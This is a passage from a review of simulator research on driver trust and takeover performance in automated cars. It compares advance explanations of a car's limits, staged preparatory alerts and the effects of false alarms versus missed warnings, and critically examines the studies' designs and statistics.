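| **Drivers can't act on doubt** | No safer at 5 s or 20 s | Safer at both |
| **Drivers can act on doubt if they have time to search** | Safer at 20 s, little change at 5 s | Safer at 5 s, little change at 20 s |
| **A named hazard mainly shows that the sensors work** | Lower trust | Higher trust, takeovers no safer |

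Experimenters would need to record both the minimum time to collision and when drivers first looked at the hazard. They should also ask drivers separately about their trust in the car's driving and their trust in its warnings.

A study comparing these messages has to give each one at exactly the same point in the drive, because timing can itself affect trust. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) compared explanations given before and after a simulated Level 4 car acted, and found that explanations given beforehand led to more trust. On a real road, a car would often have reason to be unsure well before it could identify a hazard. If a study gave each message at its natural moment, it could not separate the effect of the message's content from the effect of its timing.

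Such an experiment would also have to be large. Suppose naming the hazard changes the effect of telling drivers the car is unsure by half a standard deviation. Researchers would need about 125 drivers for each message, or 500 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at one warning time with one takeover per driver. Koo and colleagues had 16 for each message. Repeated takeovers would reduce the number of drivers needed, but drivers who had already met several stopped vehicles would be looking out for the next one whatever message they heard.

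## Telling drivers about the limits before the drive

Drivers may have only a few seconds to act on a warning during the drive. A manual, a video or a practice session can explain the car's limits beforehand, when there is plenty of time, but drivers have to remember the explanation and recognise the situation when it arises, perhaps months later.

Telling drivers about a car's weaknesses before the drive had a large effect on safety in one experiment and almost none in another. The results on trust are more consistent, as the information did not clearly lower drivers' trust in the car, and in one experiment trust rose steeply.

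### Two introductions to the same car

In *Introduction Matters* (2018), Moritz Körber, Eva Baseler and Klaus Bengler tested 40 people in a simulated Level 3 car. They gave one group an introduction meant to raise their trust in the car, and the other an introduction meant to lower it.

FAAC's *Driver Research*, an article from a simulator company, describes the three parts of the introductions. Both groups watched a video about sensors and automated driving, but the trust-lowered group's version had an extra scene in which someone took over from the car in a harmless situation. In a written description of the system, the trust-lowered group read that they might have to take over at any time, while the trust-promoted group read that this was possible but unlikely. Everyone then received a takeover request during a practice drive of about two minutes. The trust-promoted group had an empty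 road, while the trust-lowered group had to avoid a broken-down vehicle at short notice.

The main drive was 17 minutes on a motorway and included three situations, with a non-driving task between them. Taking over was optional in the first and third situations, but in the second, drivers had to take over to avoid a collision.

Six trust-promoted drivers hit the obstacle, and none of the trust-lowered drivers did. On average, the trust-promoted group took 1.15 s longer to take over, and their minimum time to collision was 0.93 s shorter. They also looked less at the road and the instruments and more at the non-driving task. The difference in reported trust was medium-sized, and drivers who reported more trust watched the road less.

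If there were 20 people in each group, a split as uneven as six collisions to none would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. For a small experiment with one critical event per driver, that is fairly strong evidence that the introduction made a difference, but it is much harder to say which part of it was responsible.

Souders, Agrawal and Peeta (2022), in *Impacts of In-vehicle Alert Systems on Situational Awareness and Driving Performance*, point out that the trust-lowered group's practice drive resembled the critical situation in the main drive. Those drivers had in effect rehearsed it, and someone who has just steered around a broken-down vehicle will probably do it better the next time, whether or not they trust the car. FAAC says the only real difference between the groups was an explicit reminder of the driver's responsibility, but its description of the practice drives contradicts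 this.

The two situations in which taking over was optional could show whether the trust-lowering introduction had a drawback, but the published accounts of the result conflict. According to the paper's abstract, the odds of overruling the automation were 3.65 to 5 times higher in the trust-promoted group. A summary by Realtime Technologies, a simulator company, says the opposite, that trust-lowered drivers took control 2.5 times as often. The abstract probably names the wrong group, since it would be odd for the drivers who trusted the car more and watched the road less to overrule it more often. If so, the introduction that prevented collisions also led people to take over when they didn't have to.

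### The same practice for everyone

Souders and his co-authors designed their own experiment to remove the difference in practice. Their 134 American drivers, aged about 29 on average, all watched a video that explained the levels of automation and what the simulated Level 3 car could and could not do. Only the ending differed. Half the drivers saw a reminder that they had to pay attention to hazards and be ready to take over. The other half saw a list of benefits that Level 4 or 5 cars might one day bring, which the researchers hoped would inflate these drivers' opinion of the Level 3 car.

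All participants then had the same practice, including a takeover in a harmless situation. The experimenter who dealt with them did not know which ending they had seen. In three motorway drives at 65 mph, participants copied numbers on a tablet until the car chimed to signal that it was unsure. On the first drive, the car then changed lanes late. On the second, a bus hid a broken-down vehicle, and the car also issued a takeover request. On the third, the car braked late for a slower vehicle.

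The table compares the trust-raising introduction with the trust-lowering one in each experiment. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| | Körber and colleagues | Souders and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Difference between introductions** | Video, text and practice drive | End of the video |
| **Takeover time** | 1.15 s longer | 0.13 s shorter (0.38 s shorter to 0.11 s longer) |
| **Minimum time to collision** | 0.93 s shorter | 0.13 s longer (0.17 s shorter to 0.42 s longer) |
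| **Collisions** | 6 against 0 | 1 against 2 |
| **Gaze on the road** | Less | No clear difference |

The endings made no significant difference to takeovers, gaze or rated trust, and the confidence intervals are narrow enough to rule out effects as large as those in the 2018 experiment.

The groups differed on only one of the 21 outcomes, familiarity. Drivers who had heard about the benefits agreed more strongly from one drive to the next that they knew or had used similar systems, although their average stayed below the neutral point of the scale. Souders and colleagues suggest that the reminder clashed with the other group's earlier beliefs about self-driving cars. With so many outcomes, the difference may also be a fluke.

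The contrast between the experiments suggests that the practice drive produced much of the effect in 2018, but doesn't prove it, because the drives also differed in other ways. In the later experiment, both groups had already been taught about the car's limits, so they probably learnt little from the reminder, and there was no group without that instruction for comparison. Everyone also heard the chime before each event, which may have helped those with inflated expectations as much as the others. The researchers had told participants that their pay would depend partly on driving safely, although everyone received the same $45.

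Over the three drives, minimum time to collision grew by about 0.8 s per drive, even though drivers looked at the road less. Souders and colleagues take this as evidence that hands-on practice helps. Practice may well help, but the three events differed and always came in the same order, so some of the improvement may be due to the later events being easier.

Other experiments also cast doubt on whether information alone prepares drivers to take over. Souders and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which printed information resembling an owner's manual did not help drivers recognise when they had to intervene. In test-track experiments, drivers supervised very reliable automation for 30 minutes, until the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Twenty-one of 76 drivers crashed, although they had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their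 own responsibilities. They were looking at the object when they hit it. Only drivers with high trust crashed, and some never put their hands on the wheel.

Those drivers apparently knew that they were responsible and still expected the car to deal with the object, which was not unreasonable after half an hour of faultless driving. In *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, DeGuzman (2023) says the wider evidence is mixed on whether knowing a system's limitations affects trust and reliance, and doubts that training focused on limitations is practical.

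### Why an expected failure may cost less trust

Prior information might still protect trust when something goes wrong. Any takeover request will disappoint drivers who expect automation to be nearly flawless, but drivers who have been told that the car hands over control at roadworks will see a request there as the car behaving as described.

The effect can be large, as an invented example shows. A driver is 90 per cent sure that her car is a good one, so the odds are 9 to 1 in its favour. She assumes that on a route with roadworks, a good car would issue a takeover request on 5 drives in 100 and a poor car on 50. A request is then ten times as likely to come from a poor car, and the odds after one request are

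9 : (1 × 10) = 9 : 10,

which leaves her 47 per cent sure that the car is good.

Now suppose the dealer has told her that even good cars usually hand over at roadworks. She expects a request on 50 drives in 100 from a good car and 60 from a poor one. The request is only 1.2 times as likely to come from a poor car, so the odds become

9 : (1 × 1.2) = 9 : 1.2,

and she is still 88 per cent sure. The car did the same thing in both cases, but the event was much weaker evidence against it once she knew that good cars do it too.

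Telling a driver about the car's limits should protect her trust only against the events she was told about. If she has heard about roadworks, she should still lose trust when the car brakes for no reason. Hearing about a weakness might also lower her trust before the drive starts. The information can also leave her trusting the car too much. If the dealer exaggerates how often good cars hand over, she will excuse requests that really are signs of a poor car. An experiment could test these predictions.

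Drivers should also respond differently to a takeover request and a malfunction. In a Level 3 car, a takeover request at a known limit means that the car has detected the limit and worked as designed. A malfunction is an error in conditions the car is supposed to handle, so it is better evidence that something is wrong.

### Trust after a takeover request and after a malfunction

Kraus and colleagues tested this account in two simulator studies at Ulm University in Germany, published in 2019. Participants played a game on a tablet while a Level 3 car drove on a motorway. After each automated overtaking manoeuvre, the researchers paused the simulation and asked participants several questions about trust, which they answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

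The first study had 31 participants with an average age of 24. All received a takeover request early in the drive and another near the end. For 16 of them, the automation also malfunctioned halfway through. The malfunction was not very dangerous because the car gave a signal, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road by itself.

In both studies, driving without a malfunction was enough to raise trust within a single session. In the first, trust rose from 4.88 at the start to 5.72 after the seventh overtaking manoeuvre. In the second, it rose from 5.66 to 6.22 in the group that had neither a malfunction nor advance information about one.

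The second study had 47 participants and no takeover requests. About half learnt in advance that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could interfere with the sensors and make the car stop, and they experienced such a stop during practice. The others heard only that the car would go into a safe mode if it malfunctioned. The car then malfunctioned during the main drive for roughly half of each group.

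| Event | Trust before | Trust just after | After more automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First takeover request (study 1)** | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
| **Malfunction, reason not explained (study 1)** | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| **Second takeover request, no earlier malfunction (study 1)** | 5.72 | 5.12 | 5.02 |
| **Second takeover request, after a malfunction (study 1)** | 5.99 | 5.80 | 5.50 |
| **Malfunction, reason not explained (study 2)** | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
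| **Malfunction, reason explained (study 2)** | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

The first takeover request lowered trust by about a quarter of a point, and the unexplained malfunctions by about half a point. Trust returned to roughly its earlier level after one more overtaking manoeuvre. By the end of the automated drive, participants who had experienced a malfunction did not trust the car significantly less than those who had not.

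Trust hardly fell when participants knew the reason in advance, and Kraus and colleagues conclude that this prior information prevented the decline. The averages fit this conclusion, and informed participants reported expecting a malfunction more than the others did (3.82 against 2.39). But the researchers showed only that the fall was significant in the uninformed group and not in the informed one, which doesn't establish that the two falls differed. A direct comparison based on their published figures gives a p-value of about 0.14, and the groups had 11 and 12 people, so the protective effect is plausible but unproven.

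Telling participants about the malfunctions also did not clearly reduce their trust before the main drive. Trust averaged 5.19 among those who had been told and 5.33 among the others. The difference was not significant, although the data are compatible with a true reduction of up to about 0.7 points.

Everyone in the first study experienced an unexplained malfunction during practice, and trust still fell by 0.63 points when it happened again. The informed participants in the second study had both the experience and an explanation. Perhaps people need to know why the car stops, not merely that it can. However, the studies had different participants and slightly different procedures, and neither tested an explanation without practice.

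Trust fell after the second takeover request and had not recovered by the final rating, whether or not there had been a malfunction. This is harder to reconcile with expectation and surprise, because participants had already experienced one request in practice and another earlier in the drive, so this one should have surprised them least. Kraus and colleagues call the result surprising and leave it unexplained.

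One possible explanation is that drivers see a single request as an exception but take repeated requests as a sign that the car often needs help. Expecting failures protects trust only if the car fails no more often than the driver expected. Participants also gave their final rating soon after the request, on a longer version of the questionnaire, so the lack of recovery may be partly an artefact. The longer questionnaire can't explain the immediate fall of 0.60 points in the group without a malfunction, because the ratings before and after that fall both used the short version.

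The experiment by Souders and colleagues doesn't support this account either. If a reminder made problems less surprising, trust should have fallen less in the reminder group once the car began to make mistakes. In both groups, ratings of how predictable the car was fell after the first drive and then partly recovered. The reminder may have been too vague to help, since it covered the driver's duties but not which mistakes to expect or why.

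### When a poor car does what the driver was told

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*, gave people much more detailed information and found a much larger change in trust. They recruited 56 participants at the University of Warwick in England, but eight dropped out because of simulator sickness or technical problems, leaving 48 who completed the experiment.

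The simulated car had Level 4 automation, and participants sat in the passenger seat with an emergency stop button. During each run of about 10 minutes around a simulated university campus, the car met up to five hazards, such as a pedestrian suddenly stepping in front of it. A weak system could handle one of the five, and a strong system four. Participants earned points for time spent in automated mode and for stopping the car when it could not handle a hazard. They lost points for needless stops and 10,000 points for a crash, which also ended the run.

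Twenty-one people rode twice with the weak system and 12 rode twice with the strong one. Before the second run, a researcher read them an explanation of what the system could and could not do. One script said the manufacturer had saved money by fitting a poor camera, which would have trouble in rain, snow and fog. The researchers gave reasons instead of simple rules so that people could work out where else the camera might fail.

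| Average | Weak system, before explanation | Weak system, after | Strong system, before explanation | Strong system, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust in the system** | 32.4% | 65.4% | 54.2% | 70.5% |
| **Accidents per run** | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| **Needless stops per run** | 0.47 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 1.36 |

Drivers therefore trusted the car with the cheap camera twice as much when they had been told about the camera. The overall effect of the explanation on trust was significant (p < .001). The changes in accidents and needless stops were significant only for the weak system.

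The wording of the trust question explains part of this. Participants were told that trusting the system meant trusting it to do what it was supposed to do "as advertised to you". Someone who has just learnt that the camera works badly in fog can honestly give a high rating to a car that fails in fog, because the car matches its description. This is a pure case of the expectation account, but such ratings are weak evidence of whether people believed the car would drive them safely.

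Crashes probably explain another part of the rise in trust. Participants rated their trust at the end of each run. All 21 people with the weak system crashed in the first run, but only 8 of them crashed in the second. A crash would naturally lower the rating given straight after it, so trust may have risen because the second run went better, whatever participants thought of the explanation.

The explanation also always came before the second run, when people had more experience. To check whether experience alone raised trust, the researchers gave 15 other people two runs without any explanation. Their trust did not change significantly between runs (p = .75), so experience alone is unlikely to have caused such a large rise. But these control participants switched systems between runs and knew the second came from a different supplier, so what they learnt in the first run was less useful in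 the second.

Khastgir and colleagues interpret the higher ratings as better calibrated trust. They propose "informed safety", which means telling drivers the automation's safety limits, what it intends to do, and enough about how it works to interpret unexpected situations. They suggest that manufacturers should build capable systems and make up for the remaining gaps by informing drivers.

The ratings are poor evidence of calibration. People trusted the strong system about 22 percentage points more than the weak one before the explanation, but only 5 points more afterwards. If the ratings measured confidence in the car's driving, people had become worse at distinguishing a system that handled four of five hazards from one that handled a single hazard, which Lee and See would call a loss of resolution in their trust.

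Trust ratings for the weak system doubled, but participants' behaviour looks more like caution. They crashed less but stopped the car needlessly more than five times as often. Some of the extra stops happened because fewer runs ended early in a crash, which left more time to press the button. The weak system could handle only one of the scripted hazards, so many of the needless stops must have come during ordinary driving or from pressing repeatedly at the same place.

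These people had learnt that the car had serious weaknesses, but not when one was about to affect the drive. Two participants in the experiment commented on the lack of warnings, although the paper does not report which system they had used. Khastgir and colleagues accept that a very weak system with a long explanation is not a good solution. They expect that showing the automation's current state during the drive, which their experiment did not do, would reduce the needless stops.

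## An early alert before the takeover request

A takeover request comes when the driver is needed, unlike an explanation before the drive, but it may leave only a few seconds to respond. Some researchers have therefore split the warning into two stages. The car first alerts the driver to watch the road, then requests a takeover only if the difficulty turns out to be real.

### Watch first, take over if necessary

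A car can give a preparatory alert earlier than a takeover request because the alert requires less information. The car can request a takeover for a pedestrian only after its sensors detect the pedestrian, who may step out from behind a bus when the car is 5 s away. To announce an upcoming crossing, it needs only its position and a detailed map. Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, therefore proposes alerts where takeovers are likely, such as at crossings, junctions and roadworks.

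An ordinary takeover request makes the driver start watching the road and driving almost simultaneously. With the preparatory alert, which Lu calls a monitoring request, the driver only has to watch the road, so for a few seconds a Level 3 car in effect becomes a Level 2 car.

Lu and several colleagues tested the scheme in a simulator in Munich and published the results in 2019. Their car approached pedestrian crossings at 50 km/h:

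| Time to the crossing | Distance | If pedestrians step out | If nobody is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| **12 s** | 167 m | Gong, "Please monitor", yellow eye symbol | The same |
| **5 s** | 69 m | Double beep, "Please take-over", automation switches off | No signal, the car drives on |
| **0 s** | 0 m | The driver should already have braked | Gong, the driver can stop watching |

Other designers have used a two-step takeover request, in which a gentle signal comes before a firm one and the driver always has to take over in the end. After a preparatory alert, by contrast, no takeover request may follow, and drivers may go back to what they were doing.

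### Pedestrians behind a parked truck

Forty-one people (35 men, average age 30) took part in the Munich experiment, and the analysis covers 38 of them. Participants played Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a tablet while the car drove. Each completed one 14-minute drive with both signals and one with the takeover request alone, and half started with each system. Every drive had five crossings. Pedestrians walked out from behind a truck or a bus stop at two of them, and the other three were empty.

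| | Alert, then takeover request | Takeover request only | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Eyes on the road when the request came** | 61 of 68 events | 15 of 67 events | not reported |
| **Hands on the wheel** | 0.38 s before the request | 2.64 s after it | p < .001 |
| **Start of braking after the request** | 1.86 s | 2.30 s | p < .001 |
| **Minimum time to collision** | 2.83 s | 2.56 s | p = .003 |
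| **Workload** | 20.6% | 26.5% | p = .002 |
| **Confidence in the system** | 84.2% | 75.0% | p = .002 |
| **Sense that the system provides security** | 84.2% | 73.7% | p < .001 |

Drivers had their hands on the wheel 3 s earlier with the alert but braked only 0.44 s earlier. At 50 km/h the car covers about 6 m in 0.44 s. The researchers point out that braking hard for that much longer would take about 13 km/h off the speed of an impact, which could decide whether a pedestrian survives. Almost nobody in the experiment was that close to a collision. The only crash in these two drives happened because a participant chose not to brake, to see whether the car would stop by itself.

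Participants rated the system with the alert more favourably on three of the five trust questions. The other two, on suspicion and underhanded behaviour, showed no significant difference. When the researchers asked which system they preferred, 31 of the 38 participants chose the one with the alert.

The alert rarely led drivers to take over unnecessarily; they braked in one of 114 cases at the empty crossings. They had to put the game aside for 12 s at each of the three empty crossings, a total of 36 s, or about 4 per cent of the drive. Between crossings they looked at the road about as little with either system (18 and 16 per cent of the time), so the alert did not leave them tense.

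Drivers with the alert received a second signal and also had 12 s of notice instead of 5, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two changes. A single takeover request 12 s before the crossing might have made them brake just as early. But the car could not yet detect which crossings were empty, so it would have had to issue the request at all five, and drivers would have taken over five times instead of twice. Avoiding those three extra takeovers is the argument for using two stages.

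### What drivers did with the seven seconds

Some of the same researchers later reviewed the videos of these drives in *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2019). They reported that every driver looked up after every alert, on average 0.7 s after it began. Drivers who prepared their hands began moving them after 2.1 s, and those who prepared a foot began moving it after 3.2 s.

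Drivers prepared less reliably with their hands and feet than with their eyes. This preparation tended to increase after a crossing where the driver had had to take over, and to stay low or fall after empty crossings. By the third crossing, all four drivers who had already taken over twice moved a foot towards the pedals, and none of the four who had not yet taken over did so. The groups are too small for this to be more than a hint, but drivers may quickly learn how seriously to take an alert, as they also do with false alarms. This would matter for braking, which requires a foot on the pedal.

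Better-prepared drivers also tended to brake sooner. Zhang and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of preparation from that of practice, because more drivers were fully prepared at their second takeover, when they also knew what to expect.

The alert has to come early enough for drivers to get ready, but if it comes too early, their attention may drift before the takeover request. Even with a gap of 7 s between the two signals, drivers in seven of the 68 events had looked up and gone back to their game by the time the request came.

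### When the takeover request never came

After the two main drives, everyone made a third, shorter one with the preparatory alert. The first two crossings were empty. At the last one, pedestrians stepped out 7 s after the alert, as before, while the driver was supposed to be watching, but the car did not request a takeover (a silent failure).

Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians. They had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel but did nothing. In interviews afterwards, all three said they had been expecting the takeover request.

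The other 35 did brake, but they started 2.37 s after the pedestrians appeared, compared with 1.82 s at the last crossing where they had received both signals, and their minimum time to collision fell from 2.91 s to 1.98 s. Practice should have made them faster, so the effect of waiting for the request was probably larger than these differences. They braked about as late as they had with a takeover request and no preparatory alert (2.30 s), even though they had been watching the road.

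The shorter time to collision may be partly mechanical. In the main drives, the automation switched off at the takeover request and the car began to slow slightly. If the automation stayed on in the final drive, as the design implies, drivers had neither that slight deceleration nor the cue it gave them.

With the preparatory alert, 35 of 38 drivers stopped for a hazard that the car had missed. The three crashes don't show that the alert was harmful, because no drive tested a silent failure without it. Without the alert, drivers absorbed in a game looked at the road about a sixth of the time, and they would probably have hit the pedestrians far more often. The true crash rate with the alert could plausibly be anywhere between about 2 and 21 per cent.

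Drivers had good reason to wait for a takeover request. They had met five hazards, counting a practice drive with roadworks, and each had come with a request. They had also heard the alert six times without a request after it, and each time the road had been clear. Their experience therefore suggested that the road was safe unless a request came, although the written instructions said that the request would come only if the car detected the critical event.

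For this reason, one of the researchers' suggestions, varying the share of alerts that end in a takeover request, seems insufficient. More crossings without a hazard would only give drivers more evidence that they are safe when no request comes. To unlearn that, a driver has to encounter a hazard without getting a request, preferably in a safe practice session.

Asking drivers to hold the wheel may help, though evidently not always, since the three drivers who crashed in Munich were holding it. Lu describes a 2013 simulator study by Gold and colleagues of similar alerts, in which drivers who watched the road with their hands on the wheel took over faster and intervened more often than those who only watched.

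### Failures that drivers can and cannot see coming

A driver who looks up at a pedestrian crossing can see why the car is alerting them, but many automation errors have no visible cause. Hopkins (2019) compared warnings for failures with and without a visible cause in *Human Automation Coordination*, a master's thesis at the University of Toronto.

Her 36 participants (17 women) were between 25 and 30 and had never used driver assistance. Before driving, they learned the limits of the simulated Level 2 car and passed a test on them. In one failure, the car followed the white edge line into a right-turn lane at a junction instead of going straight on. Drivers could see from a road sign and buildings that the junction was coming. In the other failure, the car veered to the right on a straight road without any visible cue.

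Everyone drove with and without a warning. For 19 people, a takeover request appeared with a loud beep 6 s before the failure. The other 17 in effect got a gradual preparatory alert followed by a takeover request, shown on a near copy of Helldin's seven bars projected at the edge of the road view. The bars dropped to five lit levels 26 s before the failure, to four at 20 s and to three at 14 s. At 6 s they fell below a red threshold and turned orange, and the same beep sounded.

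The table shows how many drivers had switched off the lane keeping before the failure began:

| | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Takeover request, visible cues** | 5% | 37% |
| **Takeover request, no visible cues** | 0% | 41% |
| **Seven bars, visible cues** | 18% | 94% |
| **Seven bars, no visible cues** | 0% | 82% |

Without a warning, drivers prepared to take over when they could see the junction. They put their hands on the wheel 1.85 s earlier and used the tablet 36 per cent less in the half-minute before the junction. But nearly all of them waited for the car to go wrong before taking over, and their steering afterwards was more erratic than after the failure they could not foresee.

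Warnings brought drivers' hands to the wheel sooner in both situations, especially on the straight road, where no hazard was visible. With the takeover request, drivers put their hands on the wheel 2.4 s sooner at the junction and 5.0 s sooner on the straight road. With the bars, they did so 3.7 s and 6.3 s sooner. Results from other experiments had suggested that a warning without a visible reason would be of little use, but Hopkins's drivers had learned exactly what the beep meant and what to do about it, so they didn't need to find the cause. They also had more to gain from a warning on the straight road, because without one they had no reason to reach for the wheel.

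People on Hopkins's straight road responded to the warning even though the driving looked easy, which shows that drivers respond to the car's uncertainty and not only to bad visibility. The Loughborough fog experiment had left that question open.

At both kinds of failure, drivers with the bars took over about 2 s sooner than drivers with the takeover request alone. On average, they took over 2.7 to 3.0 s before the failure, about 3 s after the beep. The bars had been falling for 20 s by then. Hopkins had told them that they could take over whenever they thought it necessary, but also that the automation was safe to use down to the red line, and most seem to have waited for that line. The earlier information made them act faster on the final signal but did not replace it.

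Hopkins warns that her comparison favours the bars. Every fall in the bars was followed by a failure, so they never gave a false alarm, as Lu's alert did at three crossings out of five. The bars also gave more notice. The experiment shows what a preparatory alert can achieve if it is always right.

### The same alert for tired and rested drivers

A good alert should work for all drivers, however much they trust the car and however tired or stressed they are. *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, 2025) examined these differences in an online simulation with 60 people. (Lars Kunze is a different researcher from the Kunze who designed the heartbeat display.) Participants experienced takeover requests in varied traffic and with different non-driving tasks, with and without a preparatory alert that communicated the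 car's uncertainty.

Trust, fatigue and stress had less influence on takeovers when participants received the alert. Participants also understood the reason for the takeover request better, found its timing more appropriate and felt better prepared. Switching away from an absorbing task remained difficult, though the alert made it modestly easier.

A weaker correlation between tiredness and preparedness could mean that the alert brought tired drivers up to the level of rested ones, which would be useful, but it can also arise from the rating scale. In a hypothetical example, rested drivers rate their preparedness at 4 out of 5 without the alert and tired drivers rate theirs at 2. If the alert makes everyone feel much better prepared, the rested drivers' ratings can rise by only one point, while the tired drivers' ratings can rise by three. The gap may then close partly because the scale ends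 at 5. Ratings were higher with the alert, so the scale's upper limit could account for some of the effect.

An online study also can't show how people steer and brake. Participants at home computers have no brake pedal and feel no deceleration or sideways pull. The study can't provide a meaningful minimum time to collision or distinguish a controlled lane change from a swerve. Feeling prepared is weak evidence of a good takeover, since the three drivers who crashed in Munich looked well prepared. The study therefore supports the view that people find a preparatory alert helpful in many kinds of traffic, but measuring the alert's effect on driving requires experiments with a wheel and pedals.

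### Takeovers that the car has planned

Much recent work on staged warnings concerns takeovers that are certain to happen, such as leaving a motorway at the right exit. *When there is no rush to take over*, published in February 2026, tested requests in three stages (information, warning and command) with 32 people in a simulator. With staged requests, drivers looked at the road and took over faster than with a single request, and they had higher trust and lower mental workload.

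A car can give plenty of notice for these takeovers. *Analyzing Driver Strategy for Scheduled Takeovers Under the Effect of Multi-stage Takeover*, which also tested 32 people at motorway exits, reports that earlier research had recommended up to 60 s. That much time can make drivers less sure how urgent the takeover is, which the stages are meant to correct. In Japan, Hasegawa, Wu and Kihara (2024), in *Two-stage transition procedure reduces potential hazards on planned transitions in automated driving*, likewise found that two stages improved lane changes after a planned takeover.

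The results agree with Lu's on speed, workload and trust, but they don't address her hardest problem, or the drivers who waited for a signal that never came. A driver approaching an exit knows that a takeover will happen, while a driver approaching a crossing has to stay ready for one that usually doesn't. *Time to Focus on the Road* (Lim, Kim and Lee, 2025) comes closer to the crossing case with a preparatory alert that adapts to how urgent and critical the traffic situation is. Using a mild alert for a quiet crossing and a strong one for a crowded bus stop might keep drivers from treating every alert alike.

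### Does the alert prevent a loss of trust or postpone it?

Drivers who saw Helldin's bars or the Loughborough heartbeat trusted the car less than other drivers, at least in poor conditions. Trust was higher with a preparatory alert than without one. One reason may be that "Please monitor" is an instruction to drivers, not information about how well the car drives. Another may be that the Munich study compared the alert with a car that interrupted a game with 5 s left to take over.

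Hopkins's results suggest that what drivers compare the bars with matters a good deal. Her bars were almost the same as Helldin's, but drivers trusted the car more with them, by 0.7 points at the junction and 0.9 on the straight road. The takeover request also raised trust, by 0.7 and 0.5 points respectively. Each of her drivers had also experienced the car failing without warning, which would make any warning look good. And because a failure followed every time the bars fell, drivers had no reason to think them too pessimistic. Either difference from the snow experiment could explain why trust rose instead of falling, so the design of the bars did not by itself determine their effect on trust.

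In Lu's experiment, the gain in trust persisted after three alerts that led to no takeover request. The published results don't show whether it would persist after a missed hazard, because they compare trust only after the first two drives, although participants also filled in the trust questionnaire after the final drive. If trust depends on what drivers expect, a missing takeover request should reduce trust especially sharply after a run of requests that always came. The alert would then keep trust high until the first silent failure but do little to limit the drop that followed.

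To test whether a preparatory alert prevents a loss of trust or only postpones it, experimenters could give half the drivers the alert before each takeover request and the other half the request alone, then let one hazard pass without a request in both groups. They would ask drivers how much they trusted the car just before that hazard, just after it and again several uneventful crossings later. The alert would have prevented some of the loss if the group that received it still trusted the car more at the end, and only postponed it if the two groups ended up level.

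Qu, Zhou and colleagues ran the longest follow-up. In *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving*, they measured trust before, during and after two simulator experiments. Drivers trusted the car more with a two-stage warning. Overall, trust rose during the sessions and had dropped four months later, but was still above its starting level. Drivers may have reconsidered their view of the car, or the impression may just have faded. The drop would count against the two-stage warning only if the drivers who had used it lost more trust than the others.

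## Wrong warnings, missing warnings and repeated use

At the simulated crossings in Munich, drivers looked up at every alert, even though three in five were followed by no problem. On public roads, the proportion of such alerts would probably be much higher, because situations that a good automated system can't handle are rare. Over months of driving, the car's owner would encounter both false alarms, in which the car warns although nothing is wrong, and misses, in which something is wrong but the car gives no warning. A miss is called a silent failure if the automation also does nothing about the danger.

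### Why most warnings come to nothing

Suppose, in an invented example, that 1 road segment in 1,000 defeats the automation. The car warns its driver before 90 per cent of these segments, but also before 5 per cent of the segments it can handle. Over 100,000 segments, the numbers would be:

| | Automation fails | Automation copes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| **No warning** | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
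| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only about 1 warning in 57 comes before real trouble (5,085 ÷ 90 = 56.5), even though the system catches 90 per cent of failures. Easy segments are so much more common than hard ones that false warnings on 5 per cent of them far outnumber the correct warnings.

If each segment is 1 km long, the driver hears a warning about every 20 km. There is a 70 per cent chance that she does not need to take over after any of her first 20 warnings. Each time, she puts down her book, looks up and sees the car continue safely without her help. In what researchers call the cry-wolf effect, she learns that she could have kept reading, which is true for 98 per cent of warnings.

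Ignoring the warnings would still be a mistake. The car fails in 1 of every 57 segments with a warning but in only 1 of about 9,500 without one, so the risk is roughly 170 times as high when the car warns. The driver is unlikely to learn this from experience, because she would have to drive many thousands of kilometres without a warning to find out how rarely the car fails in those conditions.

Whether the 4,995 warnings are errors depends on the message. "Take over now" is wrong if the car could have managed, but "I may not manage this" is still true if the car had a 1 in 57 chance of failing. A driver who has looked up 56 times without needing to may still regard the second message as wrong.

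Suppose designers made the warning stricter, so that it sounded before only 0.5 per cent of the easy segments and 70 per cent of the hard ones. About 1 warning in 8 would come before real trouble, a great improvement, but 30 failures would come without a warning instead of 10. With the same sensors, fewer false alarms generally mean more misses, so designers need to know which error does more harm.

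### Equal numbers of false alarms and misses

*Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust* (Chen and Liu, 2025) compared the two errors directly. The participants were 60 people in Taiwan, half of them women, aged 20 to 30 and with no experience of automated driving. Half searched for a letter Q among 99 Os on a tablet while the simulated car drove, and the other half just watched.

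Each person completed six drives of about 18 minutes at 70 km/h, spread over two sessions. Each drive had 15 events, roughly one a minute. At each event, the road ahead was either clear or blocked by an obstacle, and the car either told the driver to take over or did not. The car was correct in 93, 80 or 60 per cent of events, making one, three or six errors per drive. All the errors in a drive were of the same kind. Drivers rated their trust from 0 to 100 after every event.

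At 80 and 60 per cent reliability, drivers trusted the car significantly more when its errors were false alarms than when they were misses. The number of errors was the same, so the difference must come from the type of error. A false alarm led to a needless lane change, while a miss left the driver heading for an obstacle. Drivers who were searching for letters also trusted the less reliable versions of the car less than drivers who only watched. Chen and Liu attribute this to mental load, but a miss was also riskier for those drivers because they were less likely to see the obstacle themselves.

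| Takeover time | Difference | Test |
|---|---|---|
| **Miss, compared with a correct warning** | 0.65 s slower | p < .001 |
| **The same, at 93% reliability with the letter search** | 1.57 s slower | not reported |
| **Next takeover after a miss** | 0.41 s slower | p = .007 |
| **Next takeover after a false alarm** | 0.14 s faster | p = .355 |

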